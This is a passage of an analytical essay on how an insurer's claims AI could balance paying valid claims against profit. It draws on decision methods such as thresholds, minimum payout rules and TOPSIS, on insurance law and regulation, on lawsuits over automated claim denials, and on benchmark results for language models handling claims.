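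An auditor can also use a partial order to judge a choice that the order does not determine. Lercher and colleagues call a ship's violation of a rule "forced" if the ship could not have done better on that rule without doing worse on another that ranks higher or is not ranked against it. They checked the selected equilibria in seven encounters of two to four ships, and every violation was forced. An auditor could apply the same test to a claims AI. The need to check documents might justify a slow decision, but not if the AI could have decided sooner and checked them just as carefully.

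Under strict priorities, the top rule can crowd out everything below it. Lercher and colleagues limit this by giving a ship no extra credit once it complies with a rule, so that it can then pursue its other goals. For the insurer, the outcome would depend on the threshold for compliance. If the board puts claims above profit but gives no extra credit for claims above 50%, A, B and D tie on claims and B wins on profit. If the threshold is 75%, A wins because no other policy complies. This method can select B, which no weighted sum does, but the board has to justify the threshold just as it would a weight.

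The ships also had to settle on one equilibrium. Lercher and colleagues picked the one with the least serious collisions overall, and then the one with the smallest total violation of the other duties. To add up violations of different duties, they divided each by the typical size of such violations and counted them equally. This is again a weighted sum, but it now ranks 17 combinations instead of 68,921.

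### Leaving the last choice to people

In their liver-transplant study, Bertsimas and colleagues left the final choice to policymakers. Wang explains that the study used historical US registry data to simulate hundreds of rules, which were versions of seven schemes for distributing livers. One rule ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Reducing the penalty would send more livers to sicker patients far away. This would make access fairer between regions but increase transport time, cost and the risk of organ damage.

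Once policymakers fix the penalty, the rule ranks the candidates automatically whenever a liver arrives, so doctors don't have to decide then how much weight to give regional fairness. The hard choice is which rule to adopt. To help policymakers make it, Bertsimas and colleagues plotted how much improving one outcome would worsen another.

If several hundred options were compared on four unrelated measures, dozens would typically be undominated. That is too many to debate one by one. The number matters less when the options differ by small steps in a penalty, because policymakers can treat them as points on a curve and discuss how far along it to go.

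The insurer's board cannot do this yet, because B is its only option between A and C. It could ask its engineers for policies spaced every few percentage points in the share of claims paid. Suppose each additional point cost more profit than the last. A board that valued a point at between $0.67m and $1.5m would keep raising the share while a point cost less than $0.67m, and would stop before a point cost more than $1.5m. The directors would disagree only about the points that cost between those two amounts.

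## How insurance rules settle payout against profit

No real insurer can choose freely among A, B and C, because courts, legislatures and regulators limit how far it may favour profit over claims or claims over profit. They rarely say how many dollars of profit a paid claim is worth, so the industry is a good test of whether people can settle the conflict without agreeing on a weight.

### Where the two sides want the same thing

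Policyholders and shareholders share some interests, because an insurer that pays out too much may fail and leave later claims unpaid. Suppose a storm reduces the year's profit by $30m. Under C the insurer still makes $40m, but under A it loses $20m, and a few such years could ruin it.

An insurer's loss ratio is the claims it pays divided by the premiums it collects. If it collects $100m and pays $75m, its loss ratio is 75% and it has $25m left for expenses and profit. Solvency capital is the money it must hold beyond what it expects to owe, so it can still pay claims after a bad year. The European Union's Solvency II rules set this amount so that an insurer could survive all but the worst year in 200. US regulators divide an insurer's capital by a minimum based on the risks it takes. Stevenson (2019), in *Actuarial Utility and Preference Functions*, explains that the company must act when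 this ratio falls to 2, regulators may take control at 1, and they must take control at 0.7.

Above those levels the interests diverge again. In one of Stevenson's examples, a board wants a ratio of 10, because it could put any further capital to better use, while regulators always prefer a higher one. At a ratio of 9, his formulas give the board a satisfaction of 0.79 out of 1 and the regulators 0.59. He warns that the regulators may still be more satisfied than the board, because nobody has calibrated the two scales against each other.

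Paying too little is also bad for both sides, since customers leave and claimants sue. But this puts little pressure on insurers when customers cannot see how they treat claims. Most people find out only when they make a claim, after years of paying premiums, and someone who is already ill may struggle to get cover elsewhere.

Stevenson's report, written for actuaries, shows how a company can overlook claimants. He counts people as stakeholders if they can accept or reject what the company offers, so a customer counts when she buys a contract, but the relatives who would receive the money may not. In his main example, an actuary compares two new life insurance contracts by raising each stakeholder's score to the power of that stakeholder's weight and multiplying the results, so any group that would reject a contract outright can block it. The actuary first gives clients a weight of 0.65 and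 management 0.15. After discussions with management, he changes the weights to 0.60 for management and 0.40 for sales agents, and clients matter only through their likelihood of buying. The example is invented, but a real insurer that reasoned this way would have no reason to care how claimants are treated except where it affects sales.

### What an insurer owes a claimant

Courts in most US states hold that every insurance contract includes a duty of good faith. In *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha* (1979), the Supreme Court of California said that an insurer must give its policyholder's interests at least as much consideration as its own. This rule could set a minimum value for w only if someone fixed the units for measuring both sides' interests, and judges do not try to. They ask whether the insurer investigated properly and had reasonable grounds for refusing to pay. These are standards for a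 role, as critics of optimality recommend. An insurer that had reasonable grounds usually hasn't acted in bad faith, even if a court later orders it to pay.

In many states a policyholder who proves that her insurer acted in bad faith can win more than it owed her. The extra damages matter because most people don't sue. If an insurer refuses ten valid claims of $20,000 and only one claimant fights and wins, paying her $20,000 leaves the insurer $180,000 better off. Refusing all ten stops being profitable only if she wins at least $200,000. Federal law generally rules out such damages for insurance that people get through a private employer, so the outcome there depends more on how strictly judges review a refusal.

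The US Supreme Court addressed that question in *MetLife v. Glenn* (2008). MetLife both decided and paid claims under a disability plan for employees of the retailer Sears. It stopped paying Wanda Glenn, who had a heart condition, because it thought she could do desk work, although it had earlier encouraged her to apply for government benefits for people unable to work. The Court held that judges should treat an insurer's double role as a conflict of interest and weigh it with the other evidence. They should give the conflict more weight if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and less if it keeps claims staff away from people concerned with its finances or penalizes wrong decisions whichever side they favour. The majority declined to give a formula for weighing these factors, and Justice Scalia objected in dissent that this made outcomes unpredictable.

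Engineers could build both safeguards into a claims AI by keeping profit out of its inputs and reward, and by penalizing it equally for refusing a valid claim and for paying an invalid one. Equal penalties are still a choice of weights. Under the threshold rule that Gans describes, the AI would dispute a claim once fraud is 50% likely, and many policyholders would want a higher threshold.

### Minimum spending

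The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, sets a minimum loss ratio. Insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums, or 85% for large-employer plans, on medical care and improving its quality, and refund any shortfall to their customers. Private Medicare plans, which insure mainly older Americans at public expense, also have an 85% minimum, but they repay any shortfall to the government.

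The rule changes what an insurer gains by refusing a valid claim. Suppose an insurer collects $100m in premiums and must spend at least $80m of that on claims. If it spends $80m, refusing $1m of claims means refunding $1m, so its profit stays the same. If it spends $85m, it can refuse $5m of claims and keep the money. In either case, the person whose claim was refused gets little or nothing back, because any refund is shared among customers.

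An insurer can also reach the 80% minimum by paying hospitals high prices while disputing claims that it owes, because the minimum is based on total dollars spent rather than on how many valid claims are paid. The rule limits expenses and profit only as a share of premiums, so it allows $20m when premiums are $100m and $24m when they are $120m. An insurer whose customers will tolerate higher premiums may therefore earn more by letting medical costs rise.

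Insurers must meet the 80% figure because Congress adopted it, not because anything about the value of medical care makes 80% correct and 78% a mistake. Proceduralists would say roughly the same about any such number.

The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Once the high-risk rules take effect, companies will have to manage these systems' risks, check the data, let people oversee them and assess their effect on people's rights. The Act does not set a minimum payout, and its entry on insurance doesn't mention claims handling, or motor and home insurance.

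### What a minimum selects

Economists often describe an insurer as a firm that pursues profit within limits. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (Kurz, 2025) models an insurer that maximizes the expected utility of its profit, subject to limits on capital and risk and to legal, environmental, social and practical requirements. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) describes a similar method for setting premiums, which optimizes one goal while keeping others within fixed bounds. Under this approach, a claims AI would maximize profit while paying at least a share f of valid claims in full.

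| Minimum share of valid claims (f) | Most profitable policy that meets it |
|---|---|
| 30% or less | C |
| Above 30%, up to 55% | B |
| Above 55%, up to 90% | A |
| Above 90% | None |

A minimum of 50% therefore selects B, which no weighted sum does, and a minimum of 60% selects A. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, group this method with weighted sums as one that often requires a convex Pareto front. The insurer's front is not convex, but the minimum still finds B. (The lottery from the bargaining example, which pays 50% and earns $50m, would do better than B, but an insurer would struggle to reconcile drawing lots with good faith.)

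Given a 50% minimum, B is optimal in the full sense. But a director can ask why the minimum is 50%. Moving from C to B costs $30m and gains 25 percentage points, or $1.2m a point. Moving from B to A costs another $30m and gains 35 points, or about $0.86m a point. A board that pays $1.2m a point to reach B but refuses to pay $0.86m a point to reach A has to explain why points above the minimum matter less.

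If a regulator set the minimum, the board can answer that it did what the law required, and the regulator has to answer the director's question. If the board chose 50% itself, it has to give a reason for that choice, and calling B optimal doesn't give one. In practice the law requires more than this example does, because insurers promise in their contracts to pay every valid claim.

Kurz points out that each limit has a shadow price, the amount the firm would gain if the limit were slightly looser. This can help a regulator see what a rule costs, but with only four policies the price is erratic. The insurer gains nothing if the minimum drops from 50% to 49%, because B remains the best policy, but gains $30m if it drops from 56% to 55%.

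Solvency rules effectively set a minimum profit. Suppose the insurer needs at least $30m of profit a year to maintain its capital and must also pay at least 50% of valid claims. Only B and D qualify, and B dominates D, which leaves B. Two authorities, one concerned with solvency and the other with claimants, would then have settled the choice without either saying how to weigh profit against payout. If the minimum for claims were 60%, no policy would qualify, and someone would have to relax a rule, raise premiums or find a new policy.

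Limits help less when there are many goals and nobody has set a minimum for most of them. Boonen and colleagues compared models for pricing motor insurance on accuracy and three kinds of fairness: between men and women as groups, between similar individuals, and between a customer and an imagined version of her with a different gender. They report results for seven models on 100,000 contracts, and none dominates another. They chose one of the seven, a combination of two others, from a Pareto front using TOPSIS, a method that favours options close to an imaginary ideal with the best score on every measure and far from an imaginary worst case.

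TOPSIS requires weights, which Boonen and colleagues set in their experiment at 0.3 for accuracy, 0.3 for each of the first two kinds of fairness and 0.1 for the third. They suggest that regulators and insurers could set the weights to match their priorities. They also recommend TOPSIS because it doesn't need a convex front. But no weights would make it choose B for the insurer, because B is at most halfway from the worst score to the best on either measure, so either A or C always does better.

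### Lawsuits over automated refusals

The best-known dispute over a claims AI concerns nH Predict, a program built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Patients and families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealthcare used the program to cut off rehabilitation that patients still needed after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The company says medical directors make its coverage decisions and the program helps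 staff and families plan care.

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a judge found that federal law displaced most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He did not find that UnitedHealthcare did anything wrong, because a judge at this stage asks only whether the allegations would justify a remedy if they were true. He reasoned that a court could resolve the two claims by reading the insurance documents. The court would therefore have to decide what the company promised and whether it kept its word, but not how to weigh care against profit.

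The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of a million refusals, that would mean 2,000 appeals and 1,800 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversals are weak evidence about the other 998,000 refusals. But if the allegations are right, the insurer had to reverse fewer than one refusal in 500, so wrongful refusals would have cost it very little.

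HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that private Medicare plans as a whole refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so the plans reversed about one refusal in ten. The true share of wrongful refusals could be much higher, since nobody reviewed the refusals that patients didn't appeal.

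The newsletter also says that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimates, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, employees had a strong reason to agree with the program even when they were formally free to overrule it.

Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict. Cigna faces one over PxDx, which the complaint says let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna has said that PxDx only matches billing codes and does not use AI. HEALTH CARE un-covered says all three insurers are still defending themselves.

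### Who decides, and who gains from a refusal

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI to review whether care is medically necessary, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on that ground. The AI must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and cannot rely solely on group data. An insurer could not, for instance, end someone's rehabilitation only because most similar patients had recovered by then. The law would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law displaces most state rules for private Medicare plans. Requiring a doctor's decision protects patients only if the doctor has time to read the file and can disagree with the AI without being punished.

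Medicare now pays companies to review care with AI. Its WISeR program (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026 and covers treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some electrical nerve stimulators. The companies screen requests with AI and other tools, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for how well they perform on quality measures.

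Suppose the share is 15% and a treatment costs $10,000. Before any adjustment, a company earns $1,500 if it refuses the treatment and nothing if it approves it. This gives the company a good reason to look for waste, which harms taxpayers and sometimes patients, but it earns the same $1,500 for refusing a necessary treatment as for refusing a useless one. In *Glenn*, the Supreme Court gave insurers credit for penalizing mistakes whichever side they favour, whereas this payment rewards mistaken refusals. The quality adjustment can correct for that only if somebody discovers that a refusal was wrongful and the adjustment costs the company more than the refusal earned. When few patients appeal, many wrongful refusals may never be discovered.

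### Checking whether a claims AI meets the minimum

Language models still make many mistakes on insurance claims. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six of them on 3,780 motor, property and health claims. They decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Human experts, who worked on about a tenth of the sets of related cases, made the right decision 97% of the time. One of the six models, GPT-5.6-sol, wrote the claim files, so real claims may be harder or easier.

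The models' errors were also distributed differently from the experts'. The best model judged 95% of individual insurance rules correctly, slightly more than the experts' 94%. But no model got every rule right in more than 37% of cases, while the experts did so in 92%. With about 23 rules per case, the best model would get every rule right in roughly 35% of cases if its errors were scattered at random. The experts' errors must have been concentrated in a few cases. An insurer might therefore catch most human errors by rechecking a few difficult files, but this would not work for an AI that makes errors in most files.

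Enforcing a minimum would require knowing the direction of the errors as well as their number. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are valid and an AI gets 20 decisions wrong. It pays 75% of the valid claims if it wrongly refuses 20 of them, and 100% if its errors are all payments of invalid claims. Its accuracy is 80% in both cases, but only the wrongful refusals increase profit.

A regulator that set a minimum share of valid claims for insurers to pay would also have to decide who judges validity. An insurer that counted only the claims it had judged valid could report paying all of them, even if it ran C. To find out whether the insurer ran A or C, the regulator would need independent reviewers to examine a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody appealed.
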